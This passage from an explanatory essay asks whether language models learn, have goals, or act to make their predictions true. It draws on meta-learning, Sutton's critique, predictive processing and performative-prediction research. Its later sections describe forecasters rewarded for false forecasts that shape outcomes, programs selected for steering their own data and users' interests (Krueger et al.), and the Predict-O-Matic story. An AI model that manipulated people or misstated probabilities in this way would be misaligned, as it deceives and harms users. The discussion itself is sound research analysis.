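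These results refute the first premise of the fixed-weights argument, that a system cannot learn from what happens to it unless its weights change. Laskin and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a function from a long history to the probabilities of different actions. Even a program that rewrites its weights fits this definition, if we count everything that has happened to it as its input. The comparison with a will leaves out the possibility that a rule fixed in advance is a rule for learning. What a system with such a rule does will depend on facts that nobody knew when training ended.

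Some reservations remain. The researchers chose games with short rounds because several rounds had to fit in the context, and they regard this as the method's main limitation. When the context is full, the oldest moves drop out. They also built their data to contain learning, while a language model's training text consists largely of finished work, so the experiment does not show that a chatbot learns from its mistakes in the same way. (One way a transformer could learn from its context is for attention to carry out steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training.)

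Learning doesn't make the transformer an agent under the working definition either. Its training never required it to predict the next observation or the next point, so it may choose a move without representing the move's consequences.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found that networks with this kind of training behave like Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and lever-choosing tasks. Such an agent weighs the possible tasks by the evidence and chooses what is best on average given those weights. Even if the network only identifies which familiar kind of task it is facing, that is still learning, because every Bayesian learner starts with a range of possibilities and learns by narrowing them down. The limitation to familiar kinds of task becomes serious when a situation lies outside the range that training prepared the network for.

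### Fast learning in the brain

Four years before Laskin's experiment, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) used a frozen network to explain how animals learn quickly. The network was recurrent, meaning that it carries an internal state from each step to the next, and had been trained by reinforcement learning. One test imitated a 1940s experiment in which monkeys saw the same two unfamiliar objects six times, with food always under the same one. After practising on many pairs, the monkeys guessed on the first trial with a new pair, then used the result to choose on the remaining trials. The frozen network learned in a similar way from pairs of images it had never seen.

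In another test, the network chose repeatedly between two levers that paid out with unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues report that it tried both and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms. If the two probabilities had always added to 1 in training, it used that fact to find the better lever sooner. Like people, it also adjusted to new results more quickly when the probabilities kept changing. It adjusted orders of magnitude faster than training had changed its weights.

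They propose that the brain works on both timescales. Over many tasks, the chemical messenger dopamine gradually changes the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Once these connections are suitable, the region can learn a new task mainly through changes in its activity. If this is right, some of what we call learning in people is closer to learning from context than to changing weights. Simulations reproduced the broad patterns of six earlier experiments, which makes the theory plausible but does not show that brains work this way. The theory also does not support the idea that an animal could manage with fixed connections for life.

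### Sutton's objection

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the best-known defender of the view that intelligence requires continual learning. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, argues that an intelligent system does things, sees what happens and learns from that. A language model has learned from examples of what people said in various situations, and it doesn't get such examples in ordinary use. If a user reacts in a way that the model did not predict, the model doesn't change.

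Patel replied that a model can tell you what it expects a user to say, and that it may notice partway through a math problem that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton did not count the model's expectation about the user as a real prediction, because nothing in the model would change if it turned out false. But he overstated the point when he said that language models will not make any changes on the basis of what happens. When a user reports that a program crashed, the report enters the context and changes what the model writes next. The transformer in Laskin's experiment also used information about what happened to improve.

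Sutton's other complaint is that language models have no goals. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and by that definition a system without goals is not intelligent. Patel suggested that the goal was next-token prediction. Sutton answered that predicting tokens does not influence them, so it is not a goal about the world. He is right about pretraining, where the text is fixed in advance. Patel then mentioned the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton allowed that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal". He added that this is different from learning how the physical world behaves, because in mathematics the consequences of a step can be computed. He therefore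 accepts that a language model can have some goals, but still denies that it can find out for itself how the world responds.

He thinks this matters because of the big world hypothesis: the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so nobody can teach a system in advance everything it will need. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients like and how a particular company works. This argument supports learning after training, but it does not show that the learning must happen in the weights. In a written reply to the interview, Patel says that learning from the context already reproduces continual learning, and that a future form of fine-tuning during use might do so too. He was less confident in the interview, where he agreed with Sutton that continual learning is something mammals have and AI systems lack. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's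 Podcast With Richard Sutton* says that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. A model that saves notes and reads them later would be a simple example.

Notes and context may not be enough for every kind of learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton's former student Javed describes people who lose proprioception, the sense of where our limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to do so by watching their feet, replacing a sense their brains had relied on since childhood. A note saying "watch your feet" would not give them this skill. Sutton says that language models formed many new concepts while training adjusted their weights, and he wants this process to continue. A frozen model has to describe anything new in terms of the concepts it already has.

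### Models that keep changing

In the same 2026 interview, Sutton says of a language model in use that "the weights never change", and Javed explains that more context changes only the model's state. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning, so they have an interest in stressing what current models lack. Their hosts, who are investors, mention remembered facts about users and learning from context, but do not claim that the weights of ordinary assistants change. The only exceptions mentioned are two models from Cursor, which makes a code editor. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model, Tab, and then updates the weights in one batch. Everyone gets the same update, so a single user can't teach the model something that applies only to her work.

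Javed says that the alternative, updating the weights after every example, does not work with current methods. Each update also changes weights that earlier knowledge depends on, so the model loses abilities it had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Large batches reduce the damage, but a system that learns from one person's experience does not have them.

Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and names two remedies. The first is to give each weight its own learned step size, which limits how far one example can move it. Most weights would then hardly move, and new information would change only the few it concerns. The second is continual backprop, an algorithm he and colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually uses up their variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, so the network always has fresh variety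 to learn from.

Neither remedy is a simple fix for existing language models. Javed expects a model would have to learn with the new methods from the start, because it has to learn how to learn along with everything else. Combining the remedies is still a research plan, which Sutton hopes will succeed within the next couple of years.

Cursor's batch updates raise a difficulty for the claim that intelligence requires changing weights. Suppose the company updates Tab on a Friday. When Tab completes a line of code on the Tuesday before, its weights are as fixed as any other model's. It would be odd for Tuesday's work to be intelligent only if the engineers went ahead on Friday. A defender of the claim could say that the intelligent thing is the system over several weeks, just as a person may need a night's sleep to absorb a lesson. But over several weeks the system includes the engineers, who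 collect the data, decide when to train and check the results, and Sutton's complaint is that people still have to do this for the machine.

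## The predictive brain and the dark room

The objective argument depends on the premise that training a system only to predict cannot give it goals. Predictive processing seems to directly challenge that premise. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and works to reduce the difference between prediction and signal. Active inference extends the theory to movement, so that people reduce this difference both by reaching for a glass and by changing their minds about what they are seeing. If this is right, the brain is a predictor, yet people plainly have goals.

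### Two ways to correct an error

The brain has direct access only to the signals that things in the world cause. To work out the causes, it needs a generative model, a representation of which signals each state of the world would produce. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) distinguishes this model from the generative process, the part of the world that produces the signals. The model can be much simpler than the world, as long as it captures whatever affects the creature's chances of getting what it needs.

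Suppose you hear scratching at the back door around the time your cat usually comes home, and it sounds roughly as you would expect. Then the scratching speeds up with each gust of wind, which you would not expect from a cat. This mismatch is a prediction error, and you can remove it by deciding that you are hearing a branch. How far you revise your belief depends on precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable a signal or an expectation is. A faint noise through a thick door has low precision and would do little to shift a firm expectation.

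An error also disappears if the signal changes to fit the prediction. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum's *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024) describes how this could move an arm. The brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already raised. The prediction is false, and the error triggers reflexes that contract the muscles until the sensations match, so the prediction acts as a motor command. For this to work, the prediction must persist despite the evidence that the arm is hanging down, or the brain would remove the error by accepting that the arm is down.

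### Free energy and a cold body

The mathematics starts from surprisal, $-\log P(o)$, where $P(o)$ is the probability of the observation $o$ under the creature's model. (This is the quantity that a language model's training loss adds up token by token.) It measures improbability, which is different from the feeling of surprise. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, explains that a brain could not calculate surprisal exactly, because it would have to sum over every possible state of the world. It could calculate a related quantity, variational free energy:

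$$F = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log Q(z) - \log P(o, z)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(Q(z)\,\|\,P(z \mid o)\right) - \log P(o)$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state of the world and $Q$ is what the creature currently believes about it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far those beliefs are from the best ones the creature's model allows, given the observation. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. Revising beliefs shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, surprisal, because the observation stays the same. Action can reduce surprisal too, by bringing about a different observation.

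A creature that regulates only its temperature makes this concrete. Its sensor gives a reading $s$, it settles on a single belief $m$ about its true temperature, and it expected beforehand to be at $p$. It assumes that readings scatter around the true temperature with spread $a$, and that the true temperature scatters around $p$ with spread $b$. If both scatters follow the normal bell curve, free energy is, apart from constants,

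$$F = \frac{(s-m)^2}{2a^2} + \frac{(m-p)^2}{2b^2}$$

The precisions are $1/a^2$ and $1/b^2$, so the creature puts more trust in a source with a smaller spread. Suppose it expects 37 degrees and gets a reading of 35. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, it trusts its expectation a hundred times more than its sensor. The belief that minimises $F$ is the average of 35 and 37 weighted by precision, which is 36.98. $F$ is then 1.98, and changing the belief further cannot reduce it. But if the creature shivers until the reading is 37, $F$ falls to zero.

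If the sensor stays the same but the expectation is looser, with $b = 10$, the belief drops to 35.02 and $F$ to 0.02. The creature concludes that it is cold, and warming up would barely lower $F$. With the firm expectation, a small rise in the reading lowers $F$ a hundred times as much as with the loose one, although the sensor, the reading and the rule are the same. The firmly held expectation of 37 therefore works as a goal. In active inference, such an expectation is called a prior preference.

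(Trust in the sensor matters as well. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$ the belief also falls to 35.02, but $F$ remains at 1.98. The creature trusts this sensor so much that a discrepancy of 0.02 degrees counts heavily, and it has as strong a reason to shiver as in the first case. Once the belief has settled, $F = (s-p)^2 / 2(a^2 + b^2)$, so the pressure to act depends on both spreads.)

The equation does not determine that the expected body temperature is 37°C. A creature that expected 20°C just as firmly would cool itself to death by following the same rule. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that such expectations can come from experience or from natural selection, which has given animals an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar.

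### Why not stay in the dark?

If a creature's only aim is to avoid prediction error, an empty, silent, dark room looks like the perfect place to live. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) traces this thought to the mathematician David Mumford, who remarked in 1992 that a cortex with perfect predictions would be in something like nirvana. Critics turned Mumford's observation into an objection, now known as the dark room problem.

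A creature that merely predicts its hunger has no reason to leave the dark room and eat. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote Klein's point that his hunger in such a room would be easy to predict, because he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the free-energy approach, discussed the problem with the information theorist Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark in a 2012 paper written as a conversation. Thornton begins with a dilemma. If we measure surprise by how much the raw signals vary, a creature would minimise surprise by staying in the dark room. If we measure it against the creature's own interpretation of the world, we can avoid that result, but then almost any behaviour might count as reducing surprise.

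Friston chooses the second option. He says that living things minimise $H(s \mid m)$, their average surprise at sensations $s$ given their model $m$, whereas a dark room minimises $H(s)$, which leaves out the model. A fan who arrives for a match and finds the football ground empty will be surprised, even though very little is happening there, until he realises that he has come a day early. Similarly, a dark room surprises any animal whose model leads it to expect light, company and food. Some species have evolved to live in caves and are at home in the dark. Here "model" includes the creature's body and nervous system, so an eye tuned to certain wavelengths embodies an expectation about light.

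This explains why people leave the dark room, but Thornton is not satisfied. He imagines four robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the picture. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third expects checked patterns and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last understands football, recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. If all four are reducing surprise, we can predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing that it reduces surprise.

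Friston replies that only one of the robots would have the lowest average free energy, and that selection would leave that one. Clark objects that this assumes the robots have a job and that there is a period over which to average. Many different animals do well in the same wood, and it is unclear what would make one of them the best. Friston accepts that it is tautological to say that creatures survive if they keep to the states in which they can survive, and compares this to the tautology in natural selection. He also compares his principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself give the course of any particular river.

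### Explaining too much

Sun and Firestone agree that a creature would leave if it predicted "I don't linger in dark rooms", but they worry that any behaviour could be explained this way. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music in private, when nobody rewards them. Skinner said that they were reinforcing themselves. Chomsky answered that the word "reinforcement" then explained nothing, since it could be applied to anything a person likes to do. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still.

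They also ask why a creature would act when it could revise its prediction instead. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can find water or, more easily, stop predicting that she will drink. As in the temperature example, a prediction that evidence cannot change would make her act. But people refrain from drinking when they learn that the water is contaminated, or during a religious fast. One could add exceptions to the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about fasts, and a long enough list of exceptions would describe what people do without explaining it. Klein developed this into a conflict in a later paper. As Junker and colleagues summarise it, predictions must resist revision to explain action, but must be open to revision to explain how we learn what is worth pursuing.

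Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that variations in precision resolve the conflict. The body's prediction of adequate blood sugar has high precision from birth, so that prediction persists through a famine and keeps an animal foraging. In a hunger striker, political or social expectations temporarily gain higher precision than the body's. A child's view of herself as brilliant at mathematics works as a goal, but if she keeps doing badly she may lower her expectations, and the same prediction then works as an ordinary belief.

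They cite placebo treatments as an example of an optimistic prediction taking effect. People who confidently expect relief feel less pain. The effects reach as far down as the spinal cord and vary when experimenters change how confident people are. This is good evidence that expectations alter what happens in the body, but weaker evidence that they can replace desires, since people in pain also want relief.

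Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) answers by imagining a better room, with a thermostat and a drip that supplies exactly what the body needs. People would stay there if their only firm predictions were about their bodies, but most would want to leave. Perhaps that is because they also predict seeing friends and going on hikes. But a hermit might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, so what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. Sun and Firestone conclude that the word "optimistic" brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do without them.

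Pessimistic predictions make the difficulty worse. Someone going out for the evening predicts she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, she should drink more, and her friends, having heard the prediction, should encourage her. Van de Cruys and colleagues had already said that action comes mainly from precise predictions about the body's own movements. That helps with someone who predicts a stock-market crash, since no movement of hers would cause one, but less with the drinker, who is confident about what her own arm will do. If defenders say her prediction must lack the right kind of precision, they need a way to measure that precision without in effect asking what she wants.

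### Expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), give another reason to leave the room. A creature that wants to avoid errors over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, even if exploring them causes more errors at first. So it should compare plans by their expected free energy, the free energy it expects from the observations each plan would bring. There are several versions of this quantity. In a common one, the expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ is

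$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(Q(z \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(z \mid \pi)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(o \mid C)\right]$$

The first term, the curiosity term, measures how much the creature expects an observation to change its beliefs. Because of the minus sign, more informative plans score lower, which is better. In the second term, $C$ stands for the outcomes the creature prefers, and $P(o \mid C)$ is high for observations that fit them.

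Suppose a hungry creature in a dark room assigns a preference probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. It thinks there is a 50% chance of food outside, and looking would show whether there is any. If it stays, it will certainly be hungry and learn nothing, so $G = -\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. If it leaves, the preference term averages 1.20 and it expects to gain $\ln 2 = 0.69$ of information, so $G = 0.51$. The creature leaves because leaving has the lower $G$. It would leave even if it did not care about food, because with both preference probabilities at 0.5, $G$ is 0.69 for staying and 0 for leaving.

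But curiosity no longer favours leaving once the creature knows that there is no food outside and never will be. Leaving then scores 2.30, the same as staying. Sun and Firestone point out that people replay a favourite song they know by heart, and that a terminally ill patient may take the trip she always wanted, with little time left to use anything she learns. The curiosity term can't explain why someone plays a song for the hundredth time, so the preference term has to. Sun and Firestone also complain that Seth and colleagues never say whether the "long term" is a day, a lifetime or the history of a species.

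Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters, but say it gives testable predictions about, for example, where people move their eyes to get information. Kenny argues that active inference does not need expected free energy, and instead derives both perception and action by minimising a single measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

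### Beliefs, desires and red rooms

Many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. Beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas a desire moves someone to change the world. In *Predictive Processing*, a letter he decided not to publish, Klein (2020) complains that the theory has no desires, drives or reward signals. Junker and colleagues report that Yon, Heyes and Press argued in the same year that the theory cannot explain central parts of thought and behaviour unless it separates beliefs from desires. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that it makes no essential distinction between the two, and regard this as an advantage.

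Junker and colleagues think both sides have overlooked a change in the theory. When it relied on firm optimistic predictions alone, it had only one kind of state, but models that use expected free energy store beliefs and preferences separately. In such a model, table A contains what the agent expects to observe in each situation, table B contains how its actions lead from one situation to the next, and table C contains its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores a place where everything is blue. Table A changes until the agent expects blue everywhere, while red remains the preferred outcome in table C. The agent's preference is therefore separate from its beliefs, even if its designers call the contents of C "prior beliefs".

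This also explains how the drinker can expect to drink too much and still plan to stay sober. Her forecast belongs with her beliefs about what follows from what, and the sober evening belongs in table C, so she can use the forecast to choose a plan that prevents the drinking. But prediction then no longer explains everything about motivation, since something else has to determine what goes in C.

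In 2021, Sajid and colleagues tried letting an agent learn C the way it learns what to expect, by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues compare the result to a traveller who orders at random in an Italian village, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he must like it, and eats it for the rest of his life. In the simulations, learning from frequency alone gave the agent a sort of preference for whatever was common, so an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. This matters for the objective argument because it suggests that a system can acquire something like goals from prediction, but that those goals may not be sensible.

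The two versions of the theory also differ in whether the creature they describe must meet the working definition of an agent. The creature that shivers at 35 degrees might not, because it need not represent shivering as a way to get warm. It could be as simple as the thermostat discussed earlier. A creature that compares plans by expected free energy does meet the definition, whether we call its preferences desires or beliefs, because it represents what each plan would lead to and chooses on that basis.

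### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is better for particular models than for the general theory that everything the brain does reduces prediction error. Klein accepts that some local models work, including models of how the visual cortex learns to represent typical scenes, how the brain corrects a movement, and how animals learn from errors in predicted reward. These models can work even if the rest of the mind works differently, and the model of animal learning uses reward, which the general theory is supposed to replace.

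Klein's doubts about the general theory are partly about speed. If you open your front door and find an elephant in the living room, the standard account holds that the higher parts of your brain receive only the error in their prediction. If the error signal indicates little more than that the prediction was wrong, they will need many guesses to identify the elephant. If it carries enough detail to identify the elephant at once, the brain might as well have sent the whole picture. Klein accepts that the method can be worthwhile for some tasks despite these drawbacks, but thinks researchers have to show this case by case.

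*DishBrain*, a culture of living neurons that a research team connected to the video game Pong, seems to offer a more direct test. The neurons received unpredictable stimulation when they missed the ball and predictable stimulation when they hit it, and their play improved. *Playing Brains* reports that the team presents the work as support for the free-energy principle. The result fits the principle, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, in which unpredictable stimulation disrupts whatever activity came before it, so activity that leads to hits tends to survive.

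It is hard to say what result would count against the principle as a whole. Seth and colleagues describe it as a framework that generates testable hypotheses but is not one itself. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework explains. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, argue that predictive processing is a modelling tool and not a unifying theory, because researchers can adjust it without limit to model anything. Van de Cruys and colleagues would say that the adjustments are limited, because a species' body and way of life fix its starting expectations and the theory then makes definite predictions. That would be a strong answer if researchers specified the expectations before looking at the behaviour, but it does not meet the objection when they infer an animal's expectations from what it does.

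Even a critic of the general theory can accept that the temperature example and the models with a table of preferences show how prediction error can drive action. It can do so in a system with a body it can move, a closed loop in which its movements change what it senses next, and preferences to compare the results with. This leaves open whether a language model has anything like these. The temperature example also does not refute the premise that training only for prediction cannot produce goals. The preference for 37 degrees came from evolution, which eliminated animals that settled at other temperatures, rather than from learning to predict accurately.

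Friston would resist this distinction, since he regards evolution as a slow reduction of free energy in which badly fitting models die out. Klein replies that an animal can continue to exist without being well adapted. A change in the environment can make it sterile without killing it, and natural selection depends on reproduction, which the free-energy principle barely covers. If Klein is right, the predictive brain got its most basic goals from a process that favored having descendants, and accurate prediction mattered only as far as it helped animals reproduce.

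## Whether a language model acts to make its predictions true

The creature that shivers because it firmly expects to be warm can act, can sense the result, and has an expectation that evidence barely changes. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that a language model already has something like the first two. They describe it as an unusual active-inference system that perceives and acts but rarely perceives the effects of its actions.

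### Training as perception, output as action

Kulveit and colleagues hold that the model perceives during training, when text from the internet corrects its predictions. They compare this to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to a different year and different speakers. If you heard that a woman had drawn her sword and cried out against heretics, you couldn't tell whether the setting was medieval, a fantasy tale or someone playing a video game. To a listener with no other information, invented worlds would seem as real as the actual one. They think this explains some of the false statements that models present as fact.

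The model acts through its output. People put its text on web pages, carry out plans it has written, feed its answers into other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of the effects show up in the text that developers collect for the next round of training. Kulveit's example is a model that finds an especially good way to explain a formula. Its users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. In the next training run, the computation that produces the explanation predicts more of the text than before, so training strengthens it.

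In 2023 this path from action back to perception was slow and narrow, because developers trained a new generation about once a year and little of the training text resulted from the previous model's actions. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways the loop might close. Developers might train a new model on web pages from which nobody had filtered the old model's output. They might fine-tune later versions on conversations with users. Or a model might update its weights continuously on its own output and users' replies. Each loop is tighter than the one before, because the feedback comes sooner, makes up more of the data and reaches a model that shares more of its weights with the one that acted. Kulveit and colleagues predict that models in a tight enough loop would learn to change the world to fit their predictions, without anyone trying to make them more like agents.

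In the first two cases, though, one model acts and a later model perceives the effects. One set of weights writes the explanation, and a later set trains on the blogs that repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues say that successive models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another, which makes the agent a lineage of models rather than any single one. A model can also get faster feedback within a conversation by asking a question and reading the reply. Kulveit and colleagues consider this only a minimal version of the feedback loop, because what the model does in the conversation doesn't affect its later training.

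It is also unclear how much Kulveit and colleagues claim by calling a model an active-inference system. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* points out that the term covers both a theory of agency and an architecture for an intelligent system. Someone can use the theory to describe how a model and the world affect each other without claiming anything about the model's internal workings. Showing that a model has the architecture would require evidence that it compares possible outputs by the prediction errors they would lead to. The causal paths that Kulveit and colleagues list support only the claim that a model and the world affect each other.

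### What the critics find missing

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston, 2024) draws a sharper line between organisms and language models. An organism's model of the world has to capture and control how its own movements change what it senses. The organism keeps testing that model by intervening in the world, which the paper treats as essential to genuine understanding. A language model learns passively from what people have written. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) adds that a language model cannot choose what to read or ignore, whereas organisms direct their own learning and find out what matters to them by sensing the state of their bodies.

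Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference may mostly disappear once the feedback becomes tighter. Pezzulo and colleagues partly concede the point. A system with large and varied enough data might not need to act to learn, they say, because the data could cover every relevant contingency, although the system might then be confined to what people already know. But this concession is only about knowledge, and a model could learn from text exactly what happens to a human body at 35 degrees without containing anything that works like the preference for 37 degrees.

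Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* that a transformer has no separate component for controlling actions. In the brain, regions that produce movement send copies of their commands, known as efference copies, to other regions, which can then anticipate the sensations the movement will cause. Rao and colleagues' own model of the cortex pairs a network that predicts the next state with a second network, the policy, that picks the action. A transformer can write that an avocado is soft without ever having pressed one. Rao and colleagues accept that developers can treat tokens as "pseudo-actions" and train a transformer by reinforcement learning, but they object that this confuses what the system senses with what it does and makes it a less faithful model of its data.

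Under the working definition, an agent does not need a separate controller. A single network could both represent outcomes and select actions based on them. The objection is stronger against a base model, which uses the same calculation to predict a stranger's next word and to produce its own.

A system with a controller still needs a goal. janus, who wrote "Simulators" under that pseudonym, thought that an active-inference system could pursue goals only if it had something like a bias towards optimism, and was unsure where the bias would come from. Evolution presumably gave animals this bias, but nothing comparable has given a base model a firm expectation about its own condition. janus guessed that a predictor without the bias would still begin to act if its training included the effects of its output, but that it would act to make the world more predictable, a rather different goal from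 those of animals. Even that would depend on how the training works, as a simple forecast shows.

### A forecast that changes its outcome

Suppose a newspaper forecasts every week whether the shops will run out of flour. Readers stock up when the forecast is bad, so if the newspaper announces probability $p$, the shops run out with probability

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy, roughly, as a prediction that brings about its own truth. This forecast partly does so, since the chance of a shortage is 20% if the newspaper announces 0 and 80% if it announces 1. Let the newspaper measure its error as the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. The expected error is then

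$$E(p) = f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

Now suppose the newspaper retrains its forecasting program from time to time on recent outcomes, and the program treats those outcomes as if its forecasts had not affected them. It first announces 0.9. The shops run out in 74% of weeks, so after retraining it announces 0.74. The shops then run out in 64.4% of weeks, and the next forecast is 0.644. Each retraining moves the forecast 40% of the remaining way to 0.5, where it is accurate and retraining no longer changes it. The expected error there is 0.25.

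A program that chose $p$ for its effect would instead announce 0 or 1, which would reduce the expected error to 0.20. An announcement of 0.5 gives the largest expected error under the formula. If the program announced 0, it would tell readers that a shortage was impossible when the true chance was one in five, because that false forecast makes the week easier to predict than a true forecast of 0.5 does.

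The two procedures can move the same forecast in opposite directions. When the program announces 0.6, the shops run out in 56% of weeks, so training on those outcomes lowers the forecast. But raising it would reduce the expected error, because a higher forecast makes a shortage more likely. Ordinary training never accounts for this effect, since it fits the forecast to the outcomes that occurred as if a different forecast would not have changed them.

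Language models are trained on the logarithm of the probability instead of the squared error, and this log loss penalises false certainty without limit. In the flour example, a program that minimised log loss by choosing the effect of its forecast would announce a chance of about one in six (or five in six). At one in six, the true chance of a shortage is 30% and the expected loss is about 0.665, compared with 0.693 at the accurate forecast of 50%. The incentive to mislead is therefore weaker than under squared error, but it remains.

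Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show how general this is. They call a forecast a fixed point if it remains accurate once the forecaster has announced it, as 0.5 does here. They prove that every scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster without influence will, in some situations, reward a forecaster with influence for departing from the fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point. With only two outcomes, one can design a scoring rule that brings that forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but this is impossible with three or more, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. By contrast, they show that repeated retraining leads to forecasts that are fixed points or close to them.

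Retraining can still have a large effect on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI forecasting a run on a bank, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. By their formula, if the first forecast is 50%, the true chance is slightly lower, and repeated retraining brings both down to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, both rise to 90%. The chance of a run therefore depends on the first forecast, but the program never chooses a forecast because of its effect on the bank.

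Pretraining resembles the newspaper's retraining because it fits weights to text that already exists. The first two ways of closing the loop, through web pages and through stored conversations, could repeat this over several generations of models without ever rewarding one for changing the world. The explanation in Kulveit's example does succeed by spreading, but so would a confusing explanation that people enjoyed repeating, whether or not it made later text easier to predict. Continuous updating need not reward a model for changing the world either, if each update only fits the latest text. To do so, it would have to credit an output with the later reduction in prediction error that the output caused.

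### Hidden incentives

A system can receive such credit without its designers intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests in which a program could improve its results by changing its own future data. In one, the program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step and therefore easy to predict. A program could accept a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later, but programs with ordinary training did not.

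Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often did learn to make the bad prediction. The measure of error had not changed, but the copies that had made their own data easier to predict scored better at the end of each interval, so the procedure kept them.

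Another test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earned a whole point more in the next. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward. It defected, as they intended, but often cooperated once they added population-based training. A different algorithm, Q-learning, learned to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without population-based training. Q-learning estimates the value of each move by averaging past rewards. A program that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it attributes the reward from its previous move to the current one. A program trained to ignore the future can therefore still learn from its effects on the future.

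In a simulated news service, showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones. Population-based training produced better predictions of what users would click, and faster and larger changes in their interests. The researchers had built these changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training procedure can increase them. They also tried moving each program between copies of its environment so that it would not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the two small tests but not in the news service.

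These programs were tiny, and the one that played the prisoner's dilemma with population-based training consisted of a single adjustable number. A single number cannot represent the next round, so the program was not an agent on the working definition, even though training had selected it for its effects on that round. Training can therefore produce systems that influence their data without planning to. A language model that did this would count as an agent only if it also represented the effects its words would have.

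Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic" imagines a much more capable predictor. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* summarises it as the story of a forecasting system that people set up apparently just to be accurate, but that ends up interfering with the world. When it forecasts that stocks will rise, they rise. It also nudges people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *Partial Agency*, the post that the story follows up, describes foresight as full agency and myopia, the disregard of later consequences, as partial agency. The forecaster would need foresight, or a training process that selected it for results over a long period, to have a reason to prefer a predictable world, and pretraining on existing text gives a language model neither of these.

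The story also raises the question of whether a predictor would know that the forecasts were its own. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that the predictor's model of the world might simply include a thing called the Predict-O-Matic, which happens to make accurate predictions. Kulveit and colleagues expect feedback to help a predictor recognize itself. They imagine someone who sees only the pictures from dozens of security cameras and could find out which figure is her by waving a hand. Self-knowledge would make deliberate steering easier, but it is not necessary for the effect, since Krueger's programs steered their data without any model of themselves.

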